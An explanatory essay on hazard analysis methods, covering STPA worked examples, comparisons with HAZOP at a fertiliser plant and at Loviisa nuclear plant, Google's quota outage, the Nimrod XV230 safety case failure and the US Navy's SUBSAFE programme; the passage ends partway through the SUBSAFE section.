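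In the third step, the analysts check each control action against the same four types of unsafe control action as for the pressure vessel's vent: not given when needed, given when dangerous, given at the wrong time, and stopped too soon or continued too long. The handbook counts an action given in the wrong form or amount as the second type, and one given in the wrong order as the third. The fourth type applies only to continuous actions.

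A complete statement of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard that could result. In one of the handbook's examples, the automatic brake computer provides the brake command during a normal take-off, although the same command is correct on landing. Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because STPA covers the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work.

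The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which describe why the controller might give the unsafe action and why a safe action might not be carried out or might have no effect. Engineers use these scenarios to write requirements, change the design, plan tests or choose leading indicators.

Each item in the analysis has a label linking it to the one before, so an auditor can trace a requirement back to the loss it guards against, or start from a loss and find the requirements that protect people from it. The auditor can also check that the analysts considered all four ways each control action could be unsafe. It is harder to check whether the diagram includes every controller, because the later steps will not reliably reveal one that the analysts left out.

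### From a loss to a valve

Ammonia plants make fertiliser from hydrogen and nitrogen. Before the gases react, the plant must remove carbon dioxide from the hydrogen-rich stream. A vessel called a methanator then converts the remaining carbon oxides to methane, because the oxides would harm the catalyst downstream. If conditions in the methanator become dangerous, an automatic system shuts it down (a "trip").

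According to Leveson, the HAZOP team did not identify the need to close the seal gas supply valve when the methanator trips, and this omission contributed to the hydrogen fire. A plant feeds seal gas under pressure to the seals of its machinery to stop other fluids leaking out. Leveson does not reproduce the STPA team's worksheets, so the following illustrates how STPA would treat that valve. It assumes that the seal gas contained hydrogen and that an automatic trip system was supposed to control the valve.

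The losses are injury to people and damage to the plant. The hazard is that hydrogen escapes to where it can ignite, and the constraint is that hydrogen must stay contained, including during and after a trip. In the control structure, the trip system controls the seal gas valve, and the operators supervise the trip system and can operate the valve by hand. The control action is closing the valve.

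| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The trip system does not close the valve when the methanator trips |
| Given when dangerous | The trip system closes the valve while the machinery is running and its seals need gas |
| Wrong time or order | The trip system closes the valve so long after the trip that hydrogen has already escaped |
| Stopped too soon | The trip system lets the valve reopen while hydrogen can still escape |

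The plant's designers had overlooked the action missing in the first row. In one possible loss scenario, the methanator overheats and trips. The trip system closes every valve on its list, which omits the seal gas valve because the designers thought of the trip as protecting the methanator and of seal gas as a service to other machines. The operators see that the trip has finished and believe that the plant is isolated. Hydrogen keeps flowing through the open valve, leaks out and ignites. All the equipment works, and the operators' belief would be reasonable if the trip covered what they thought it covered.

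When the methanator trips, the trip system must therefore close the seal gas valve within a time that the designers have to specify. The operators should also be able to see the valve's actual position. But the second row of the table limits this requirement, since closing the valve too readily could cause a leak at the seals. The designers would have to settle this conflict on paper. At Moerdijk, nobody had settled a similar conflict between keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas reach it.

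The fourth step also covers cases where the trip system sends the command but the valve has stuck, or someone has bypassed it with another pipe. A HAZOP team would probably find these, since gas would be flowing when the designers intended it to stop. The missing command is harder to find with guide words. If the design never included a command to close the valve, gas that keeps flowing after a trip is not a deviation from the design. A HAZOP team could still have caught the problem by checking every line with the plant in its tripped state, but the method does less to prompt that check.

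### Two teams and one fire

Jamal and colleagues reported the comparison in a 2022 paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, which Leveson summarises. The system was the plant's carbon dioxide removal section, which had both automatic and human controls. A HAZOP team from several disciplines studied it before the plant started up. Facilitators with decades of experience led the team, and other experts independently reviewed its results. The team also used a method for checking layers of protection. It produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, controls and procedures.

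After the fire, a second team applied STPA to the same section. Its members did not know about the fire, its causes or the repairs, and they used only information that existed before the plant began operating. They could ask questions about the system that arose from the analysis. Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience of their method. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time, and knew the plant less well.

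Both methods found ordinary physical problems such as a blocked or broken valve. Only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections that the plant later made. The researchers also listed what the HAZOP had not adequately considered, including missing feedback, untested assumptions about how operators would behave, and conflicting commands, such as an automatic trip downstream just as a person commands a valve to open. One item on the list, an automatic trip that works in every case except one, closely matches the seal gas valve.

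This is a better test than most because the teams were expert, the plant was real and the flaw had caused a fire. But the researchers chose an incident that the HAZOP had missed, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA. Suppose a plant has 100 flaws and each method independently misses ten at random. STPA would then find about nine of the ten flaws that HAZOP missed. A test using one of those ten would probably show STPA succeeding where HAZOP had failed, even though the two methods were equally good. A test using a flaw that STPA had missed would probably favour HAZOP by the same margin, but accidents at plants that use HAZOP rarely reveal such flaws, because engineers presumably fix what the HAZOP finds.

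The result is therefore good evidence that STPA can find a serious flaw that a competent HAZOP overlooked. It is much weaker evidence about which method finds more flaws overall, which one incident at one plant cannot settle. Leveson also gives no count of the STPA team's recommendations to compare with the 436 actions, so a reader cannot tell how many minor or mistaken findings came with the important one.

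The second team's ignorance of the fire was a strong safeguard, though probably not a perfect one. Experts asked to re-examine one section of a working plant may guess that something has gone wrong there. The people who answered their questions may have known about the fire, and even answers drawn only from old documents can show which questions are worth pursuing. The time spent answering is also part of the effort STPA requires.

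One of the researchers who evaluated STPA probably also helped to develop it. The names in Leveson's reference to the paper are scrambled, but they include "John" and "Thomas, P.", and her co-author on the handbook is John P. Thomas, who helped to develop the method. The finding could still be right, but it would be more convincing if people with no stake in either method repeated the study.

Leveson and Thomas made a much broader claim in 2018, that in many evaluations STPA had found everything the traditional methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. They referred readers to presentations at MIT workshops. By 2026 Leveson was more careful, at least about HAZOP. She wrote that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that the published ones have weaknesses, including very simple test systems and STPA teams who were new to the method. Using inexperienced teams would tend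 to make STPA look worse than it is. She called for more comparisons, including of cost. The most useful design would give several teams of similar skill the same systems, assign the methods at random, and count the flaws each team missed as well as those it found.

### A nuclear plant with little to add

The strongest counterweight to the fertiliser study is *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025), which applies STPA to the backup cooling of the spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. Spent fuel keeps producing heat, so if the main cooling fails, the water in the pool eventually boils. The backup system pumps in water to replace what boils away, drawing it from an emergency tank, a sump that collects water for reuse, or an outside source such as a fire engine.

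Koivisto defined one loss, the melting of fuel in the pool, and two hazards. The water could boil down to the top of the fuel, or something could clog the channels through which water cools it. The system has no automatic control. Staff set the valves and start the pump, so most of the unsafe control actions are theirs. In one of these actions, a field operator connects the wrong water source. In the scenario behind it, the operator connects the empty emergency tank because the instructions are wrong, or because the operator follows the wrong procedure or misunderstands the situation. In another scenario, the operator does everything correctly, but air in the pipe wrecks the pump because nobody can reach the air release valve during a severe accident.

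The plant already had a detailed risk model of this system. Analysts build such models using failure mode and effects analysis, which lists each component and the ways it can fail, and a separate study of human errors. The existing model covered 27 components with 40 failure modes, and four operator errors. Koivisto's STPA found all 40 failure modes and scenarios similar to the four errors. It also described human error more fully. The old model had a single entry for an operator who does not recognise the need for the system or fails to operate it, whereas STPA described different ways this could happen.

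Koivisto calls the method promising but concludes that it offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". Experts from the nuclear industry told him that the control diagram was the most useful part, because it brought information from many documents into one picture that people from different fields could discuss.

The two results are compatible. The fertiliser plant's flaw lay in automatic logic and in what people might assume about it, which is where STPA should have the greatest advantage. The Loviisa system is simple, has no automation, and had already been through several rounds of analysis. The Loviisa study also had no hidden accident for STPA to uncover, so it could test whether the method matched an existing list but not whether its extra scenarios would have prevented anything. Together, the results suggest that STPA is more useful as software, automation and shared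 control increase, and that a simple hand-operated system may not justify the effort.

### Google's quotas

Google's internal services, by contrast, consist almost entirely of software. The company's site reliability engineers, who keep these services running, traditionally set targets for how often each one may fail. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains that such targets do not suit losses that must never happen, such as leaks of private data. The engineers also found that their usual diagrams of how data moves between programs, some with more than 100 boxes, were too complicated to search for flaws.

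Their main example is an outage in 2021. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program known as the quota rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. "Reduce the quota" is a control action, and it is unsafe when the new quota is lower than the service needs. Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for the cause in four places:

- the rightsizer may decide wrongly
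- it may receive wrong feedback or none
- its command may never reach the quota system
- the quota system may respond wrongly

The first two of these answer the handbook's question about why a controller gives an unsafe action, and the last two answer its question about why a safe action fails.

The problem in 2021 was in the feedback to the rightsizer. Engineers had paid close attention to its algorithm but much less to the complicated calculation of how much each service was using. That calculation produced too low a figure for a critical service, and the rightsizer, working as designed, scheduled a cut. The system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody had set it up to send an alert that a cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

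For those weeks the system was in a hazardous state but had not yet suffered a loss. Falzone and Treynor Sloss regard this distinction as one of the most useful ideas in the method, because a hazard can last long enough for people to notice it and act. A chain of events leading to the outage would include the same facts, but it would not prompt an engineer to ask how anyone could have detected the hazard before the outage.

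According to the article, Google's engineers have since used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many systems, though it does not claim that STPA predicted this outage. They found hundreds of scenarios, and each analysis took some weeks of engineering time. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) goes further, reporting that using STPA at the design stage prevented major incidents and saved months of rework. According to the programme for a 2026 workshop by Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, one of the presenters has applied STPA or CAST to dozens of critical systems at Google over five years.

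These reports show that a large company with no legal duty to use STPA finds it worth paying for. They are weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives. Google has not published figures from another method applied to the same systems, and no one can observe the outages STPA may have prevented. Some of the hundreds of scenarios might never have led to a loss, and ordinary testing might have caught others. Google is also not wholly independent of the method's developers. In March 2026 Thomas, one of those developers, taught a practice session at the STAMP workshop with Klein and Holthaus, two of the Google staff who promote STPA.

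### Who can do it, and at what cost

Holthaus is more candid about the difficulties of training Google's own staff in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. The company began with a class of 40 people in 2021. Examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interested the engineers, but they did not see how a spacecraft applied to their software. Google then tried a two-day class on control structures alone. Its seven participants each modelled a different complex system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about all of them to give useful advice. The hardest thing to teach was how much detail to include.

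A later three-day workshop covered the whole method. It filled up within days, but only about half of the people who registered came. Most attendees said they enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. Google has since moved to short recorded lessons with templates, and plans for an expert to join a team once it has started. In the podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company describes adapting the "pure" method to make it more practical for commercial software.

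Experts can nevertheless get results quickly. A control structure for a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes, but Holthaus shows one with only four, from which the team immediately saw that one controller lacked feedback it needed. He says the scenarios can narrow a search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred. But engineers have to know which boxes to draw, and Holthaus says they learn this more through practice and an expert's guidance than in a classroom.

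The evidence on how much effort STPA takes conflicts, partly because people count different things. The fertiliser study compared a small STPA team with a large HAZOP team that met for longer. At Loviisa, the older analyses already existed, so all the time spent on STPA was extra. Neither count includes the years it takes to train an expert. A company starting from nothing should expect its first analyses to be slow, and should probably hire someone experienced to lead them.

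Results also depend on the analyst's judgement. Koivisto notes that the number of scenarios varies greatly with how readily the analyst combines similar causes. The count is therefore a poor measure of thoroughness, and the same caution applies to the HAZOP's 436 actions. Some differences between analysts are harmless. Koivisto classed connecting the wrong water source as a problem of timing or order, and still found the scenario, although the handbook's scheme would more naturally class it as giving a wrong action. Leveson and Thomas similarly argue that an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will usually find the same problem in the next step.

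A missing controller or a badly chosen boundary would do more damage. Neither the fertiliser study nor the Loviisa study used two STPA teams to analyse the same system separately, so neither shows how far two competent teams would agree. That is a serious gap for an auditor, whose conclusion should not depend much on who did the analysis. Until someone measures this agreement, an auditor has good reason to have a second analyst draw the control structure independently, and to compare the two diagrams before relying on either.

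### Whether to attach probabilities

Koivisto also complained that STPA gave him no way to rank its many scenarios. This reflects a long-standing dispute between Leveson and analysts who quantify risk.

Leveson and Thomas argue that a failure probability makes sense only for events that vary randomly in a stable pattern. Valves wear out in roughly that way, so records of old valves are some guide to how new ones will fail. Software and people do not behave like that, and a design error is either present or absent. Their handbook cites an aircraft battery whose maker had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

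The seal gas valve shows the problem. An analyst might look up how often such valves fail to close on command and find a figure of, say, one in a thousand. But if the trip system never sends the command, the valve will stay open every time the methanator trips, so the figure is irrelevant to the fire even though it is correct for the valve.

Risk analysts can reasonably answer that even if a software flaw is always present, the conditions that trigger it arrive with some frequency, and that a probability can also express how unsure someone is about whether the flaw exists. Leveson could reply that nobody can estimate how often a flaw will be triggered without knowing what it is, and that people should repair a flaw once they know about it. This reply works well for a new design but less well for an old plant, where, as Koivisto notes, the owner probably cannot fix everything and has to decide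 what to do first. Finland's nuclear regulator also requires a probabilistic risk assessment for every power reactor, so analysts at Loviisa have to estimate probabilities.

The handbook suggests ranking findings by the losses they lead to, which helps when some scenarios kill people and others only delay a delivery. This ranking would not have helped at Loviisa, because every scenario there led to the same loss.

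Koivisto cites Berger and colleagues (2024), who scored each scenario by adding a "risk priority number" to STPA in a study of the water supply to two reactors at Olkiluoto, another Finnish plant. To calculate this number, an analyst usually rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings. The scores make scenarios easy to sort but can mislead. A catastrophe that is unlikely and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate problem scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and ranks higher. Koivisto calls this kind of ranking crude.

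A better compromise is to use STPA to decide what goes into a fault tree. The analyst joins the events in the tree with "and", multiplying their probabilities if the events are independent, or with "or", adding them as an approximation if the events are rare.

This example uses a simplified version of the Loviisa system with invented figures. Cooling fails if the operators do not recognise that they need it (probability 0.01), or if both the plant's own pump (0.02) and the external connection (0.1) fail. The probability that both supplies fail is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so the total is about 0.012. The operators account for about five-sixths of this total, but the fault tree contains only one line about them.

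STPA can improve the tree in two ways. It can replace that line with separate scenarios, such as a wrong instruction or a mistaken belief that the tank is full, each with its own remedy. It can also reveal causes that the branches share. In one of Koivisto's scenarios, flooding or radiation keeps the operator from reaching the valves. If the same flood also kept staff from the external connection, the two supplies would no longer fail independently. If such a flood had a probability of 0.005, the total would rise from 0.012 to about 0.017, although no component had become less reliable. Bao and colleagues (2023), whom Koivisto cites, use a variant of STPA to look for common causes that could defeat several backup systems in digital nuclear controls at once.

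A plant may be able to estimate the chance of a flood from its records, but it has no such basis for estimating the chance that an instruction is wrong. Somebody can instead read the instruction and find out. It therefore makes sense to assign probabilities to events that have records, and to list suspected design errors separately, each with a named person who must check it and correct it if necessary. If a regulator insists on a single total, the analyst can estimate the remaining probabilities by judgement and label them as such, so that an auditor can see how much of the total comes from records and how much from opinion.

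## The Nimrod aircraft and the limits of safety cases

Engineers often use the results of a hazard analysis to argue in a safety case that a system is safe enough. Someone else then decides whether to accept the safety case. By 2005 the British Ministry of Defence had accepted one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

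Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. Leveson considers the accident typical of what happens when assurance comes after the design is finished. Both think this safety case was bad, but they disagree about how much safety cases in general are to blame.

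### Three changes and a fire

Haddon-Cave traces the fire to three design changes over twenty years. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, ran a hot-air duct through a bay next to a fuel tank. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected extra air conditioning to the duct, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment.

During refuelling, fuel probably overflowed from a tank, ran back along the outside of the aircraft, seeped into the bay and caught fire on the duct. A leaking fuel coupling is the next most likely source. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so nobody can be certain. In a speech to the Nuclear Industry Association, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because they could not reach it and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

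Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the loss of the Nimrod "a pure technical failure". But the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, judges in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* that there is at least an even chance that no part failed. The duct was meant to be hot, and the tank's overflow valve was meant to release fuel. Both descriptions can be true if Haddon-Cave meant that the design was bad. As at the English chemical reactor, a list of component failures would probably have missed the problem.

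### What the authors got wrong

Safety cases spread in Britain partly because detailed rules could not keep up with new technology. After an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, killing 167 people, the judge Lord Cullen described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". Operators would have to think about the dangers of their own systems, because they know them best. From September 2002, regulations also required safety cases for military aircraft.

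The Nimrod's operators had almost no part in theirs. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and a project team in the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of the errors that resulted:

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The crew used the duct only to start the engines | They used it routinely throughout the flight |
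| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover every part |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak rate in the last row was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. If it was for a single coupling, the gap would be smaller, but the regulator still calls the estimate far too optimistic.

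A member of the aircrew could have corrected the second row in a minute, and anyone who looked inside the bay could have corrected the first. But operators at RAF Kinloss, a Nimrod base, did not know that the safety case existed. The full version was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights Haddon-Cave's comparison of the work to archaeology. The people who wrote the safety case dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for gaps in its safety.

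BAE Systems also handed over the analysis unfinished, with 40 per cent of the hazards "open" (work on them remained) and 30 per cent "unclassified" (nobody had rated the risk). Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the duct, was both open and unclassified.

### Who relied on whom

Haddon-Cave's summary does not use Leveson's method, but his findings fit readily into a control structure:

| Who | Duty | What happened |
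|---|---|---|
| Defence Logistics Organisation | Support and oversee the project team | Concentrated on cutting its costs by 20 per cent in five years |
| Nimrod project team | Manage the work, decide whether to accept it, and rate the remaining risks | Gave the task to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Advise the project team independently | Signed off the work without reading any of the reports |
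| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Hid from its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified |

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task properly. The project team relied on that impression and on QinetiQ's approval. But QinetiQ was relying on BAE Systems too, so its approval added almost no assurance. If three organisations each independently catch half the serious errors in a document, one error in eight gets past them all. The same three signatures could appear on a document that only the first organisation had read, in which case half the errors would get past.

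In STPA's terms, the project team took an unsafe control action when it accepted the safety case while H73 was still unassessed. The team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". It shared everyone else's mistaken process model, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment only since about 1989, so roughly half of that record provided no evidence about the combination of changes that probably caused the fire. Haddon-Cave thinks the rupture of a duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake-up call".

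QinetiQ's formal position was weak. It never clarified its role, and it sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting. As an adviser it could object and withhold its signature, but it presumably could not order BAE Systems to finish the analysis or stop the project team from accepting it. Haddon-Cave reasonably blames QinetiQ for not reading the reports. A more diligent adviser would have found the open hazards, but would still have depended on the project team to act. The team had also failed to properly appoint a safety adviser to audit the safety case. In the US Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, reviewers have their own authority.

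The pressure on the project team came from higher up in the Ministry. A 1998 report had warned that shrinking resources conflicted with growing demands on the Nimrod fleet, and called for managers who were alert to threats to safety. Over the next eight years the Ministry went through repeated cuts and reorganisations. Haddon-Cave concludes that financial targets displaced airworthiness as the priority, and he criticises two successive heads of the logistics organisation by office. Leveson describes this kind of drift at Bhopal, and an auditor who examined only the safety case would have missed it.

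### Leveson's case against late assurance

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe show confirmation bias: they look for evidence in favour and overlook the rest. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on an email list for safety engineers, she adds that reviewers share this bias and that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge a new argument for each system. She expects rules based on past experience to work better. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, also concludes from earlier research that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

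*Probative Blindness*, a paper on safety assurance, helps explain why the bias matters. Regulators typically assume that an activity that can demonstrate safety would also reveal danger. To see what happens when that is false, suppose one aircraft type in ten has a hidden fatal flaw. Reviewers who look only for supporting evidence might approve every sound type and nine in ten of the flawed ones. Their approval lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.99). Reviewers who search for flaws might approve every sound type but only two in ten of the flawed ones. Their approval lowers the chance to about 2 per cent (0.02 ÷ 0.92), but someone who sees only the signature cannot tell which kind of review took place.

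Leveson also objects to assurance that comes late. A modern system may contain millions of lines of software, changing a finished design often introduces new problems, and changing the requirements late can make the whole project fail. She partly blames older hazard analysis methods, which can't be used until the design is fairly detailed. The workshop slides *Design and Assurance of Control Software* (Leveson, 2025) describe software assurance as very expensive and limited in power.

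Her alternative is to check each design decision against constraints set at the start, so that assurance builds up along with the design. For the Nimrod, one constraint would have been that fuel must never reach a surface hot enough to ignite it. The engineers who fitted the duct could have recorded when it would be hot and why no fuel could reach it. The new air conditioning in 1979 changed when the duct was hot, so someone would have had to check the constraint again. For the refuelling equipment in 1989, engineers would have had to ask where an overflow would go. This reconstruction relies on hindsight, and the engineers might have given the wrong answers. But they would have faced a specific question at each change, whereas the safety case team had to find the combined effect of all three changes decades later.

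Early constraints could not help the people who inherited the aircraft in 2001, though. They had an old fleet with poor records and could only assess it retrospectively. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have saved XV230 implies that late assurance can work, at least where a remedy is affordable. For example, the Air Force might have stopped using the duct in flight without redesigning the aircraft. Leveson's point about cost is stronger for a new system whose basic requirements are wrong.

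### The defence of safety cases

Defenders of safety cases accept some of these criticisms. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but take confirmation bias seriously. Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist at the University of York, agrees with Leveson about timing. In an article that the Military Aviation Authority summarises, he warns of the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers who found problems too late to fix them explain why each one is acceptable. He recommends starting the safety case early enough to influence the design. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes this as normal practice for offshore oil installations, where engineers use the first hazard analysis to modify the design.

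The best argument for a safety case is that it makes people commit to claims that others can test. Once BAE Systems had written that the bay had a fire suppression system, any reader could check whether it did, whereas the general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" gave nobody anything to check. The reports also showed which hazards were still open, so readers could see that the work was unfinished. A detailed rulebook often leaves unstated why compliance should make a system safe, so a reviewer has less to challenge.

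In the 2014 exchange, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft don't suffer from it too. Leveson had argued earlier that people following a required process are not subject to the bias, because nobody has to select what evidence to show the regulator. That claim is too strong, since Shell's staff at Moerdijk carried out a required risk assessment of the new catalyst and assumed that its properties had not changed.

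Food safety provides another counterexample. British food businesses follow set steps for hazard analysis. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod with a butcher who had such a plan and whose products caused a disease outbreak. The plan contained false statements and impossible claims about how fast meat would cool. It also left out the handling of bought-in products, where its fatal mistakes lay. The inspectors missed all of this. A fixed process limits which questions people can skip, but people can still answer the questions carelessly.

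*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a message on the same email list, objects to the term "confirmation bias". It accepts that people may wrongly conclude that a system is safe more often under safety cases than under fixed rules, but does not accept that confirmation bias is the reason. The remedy depends on the cause. Telling reviewers to look for contrary evidence should help if they are biased, but it would have done little for QinetiQ, which had not read the reports.

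Leveson's critics agree with her that reviewers need to be adversarial. A participant's summary of the exchange records broad agreement that a safety case cannot replace competent review and makes strong opposition from reviewers more necessary. A regulator could require reviewers to look for "defeaters", facts that would make a claim false. For the Nimrod, a flight crew's account of when they used the duct would have been a defeater. Kelly points out that organisations put more effort into training people to write safety cases than to criticise them.

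### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases are worth their cost. Habli and colleagues say that supporters justify them with theories of argument and plausible common sense, and that most other safety activities have not been shown to be worth their cost either.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the offshore oil industry. Zotov writes that major accidents in the North Sea ceased once safety cases became compulsory. Leveson's 2011 paper says the industry's accident rates are much higher under safety cases. Wilkinson singles out this claim as "bold" in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*.

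Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. Offshore drilling is dangerous whatever the rules, so its accident rate may be high for other reasons. Major accidents are also rare enough that a long period without one can be luck. If they happened at random, once every 15 years on average, there would be about a one in seven chance of having none in a given 30-year period. The North Sea industry also changed in other ways after Piper Alpha.

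A smaller experiment would be more informative. Researchers could plant known errors in several safety cases, ask some reviewers to confirm the arguments and others to refute them, and count the errors each group finds. They could also ask a third group to perform an STPA on the same system. This would test the step that went wrong with the Nimrod, though it would not measure accidents.

### The method and its misuse

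In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson states that the Nimrod report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's summary only partly supports this. He calls the military's safety case regime "ineffective and wasteful", but he treats the Nimrod safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident, an opportunity that the people involved wasted. He recommended keeping safety cases, bringing the work in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his reason, which is that they should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

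The accident shows that an organisation can complete a safety case, obtain an independent signature and accept the result without anyone checking the most important facts. Another method might also have failed if the same team had used it. A team that believed the duct was hot only during engine start could have made the same assumption in an STPA. STPA would at least have required them to ask how the aircraft could become unsafe, but they would still have needed a pilot to tell them how crews used the duct.

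Misuse on this scale still counts against the method if it keeps happening. Haddon-Cave thought that faults such as excessive length, outsourcing to consultants and neglect of operators were common in safety cases, including non-military ones. He also found that auditors tended to examine process rather than substance, much as the Dutch inspectors at Moerdijk had relied on documents. After his review, the Military Aviation Authority found in its own audits that people still poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case. Safety cases need unusually honest authors and determined reviewers, so they will often go wrong in organisations that are short of both.

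British regulators have nevertheless kept safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority did not even adopt the new name. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still requires an adequate safety case under its standard site licence, according to its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. Its guidance for inspectors has an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings. Some researchers now propose safety cases for AI companies as well.

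Regulators can also use STPA and safety cases together. In *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani use STPA with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. Engineers can use STPA to look for hazards during design, and the safety case to explain why they think they have dealt with each one. An auditor can then pick the worst hazards, trace the argument for each, and check its claims against the real system and the people who use it. On the Nimrod, an auditor who started with hazard H73 would have found that nobody had properly assessed it.

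## How the US Navy audits submarine safety

The people who check the US Navy's submarines can keep a vessel in port, whereas QinetiQ was only an adviser on the Nimrod. Under a programme called SUBSAFE, a new or newly overhauled submarine may not go to sea until an office independent of its builders and project managers agrees. When Leveson described SUBSAFE in *Engineering a Safer World*, it had run for nearly fifty years without the loss of any submarine it had certified.

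The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963, about forty years before Leveson published STAMP, so the program does not derive from her work. She studied it later and argues that it follows most of the principles in her book. The control structure in her account is therefore her interpretation of the Navy's arrangements.

### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's best explanation, which Sullivan presented to Congress when he was responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. At least one pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited the electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with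 compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine, but the Navy let it sail. Investigators also found that records of work on the submarine were incomplete or missing.

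The Navy set up SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss and issued its requirements that December. They cover only keeping the hull watertight and keeping the systems that let a submarine recover from flooding in working order. For each class of submarine, engineers list the parts that matter for either purpose, and the requirements apply only to those parts. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks this narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical and easier to accept.

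### What counts as evidence

The Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning verifiable statements of fact about the quality of a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests. For a weld, this includes the welder's qualification, the test results and the signature of the person who did the work. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine and will not certify work without them, however well it was done. It does not use probabilistic risk assessment for certification, because the results usually cannot be verified.

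This rule would have exposed some of the Nimrod's errors. Anyone claiming that the bay had fire suppression would have had to produce an inspection or test record, and no honest record could have existed because the bay had no fire suppression. The rule helps less when the requirement is wrong, as the nitrogen standard was at Moerdijk.

Certification can lapse after delivery. Under "re-entry control", anyone who works on a listed part must write down the planned work and the standard it must meet, and sign for the result. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical items at fixed intervals. A submarine that misses one of these inspections may be barred from diving unless the Navy's engineers approve a waiver.

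### Who can stop a submarine

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, divides control of SUBSAFE among three groups. Programme managers run the building or maintenance of particular submarines and are responsible for cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs are acceptable. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits compliance. The Navy calls this the separation of powers, or the "three-legged stool". Programme managers can choose only among designs that the technical authority has accepted, even when they are late or over budget.

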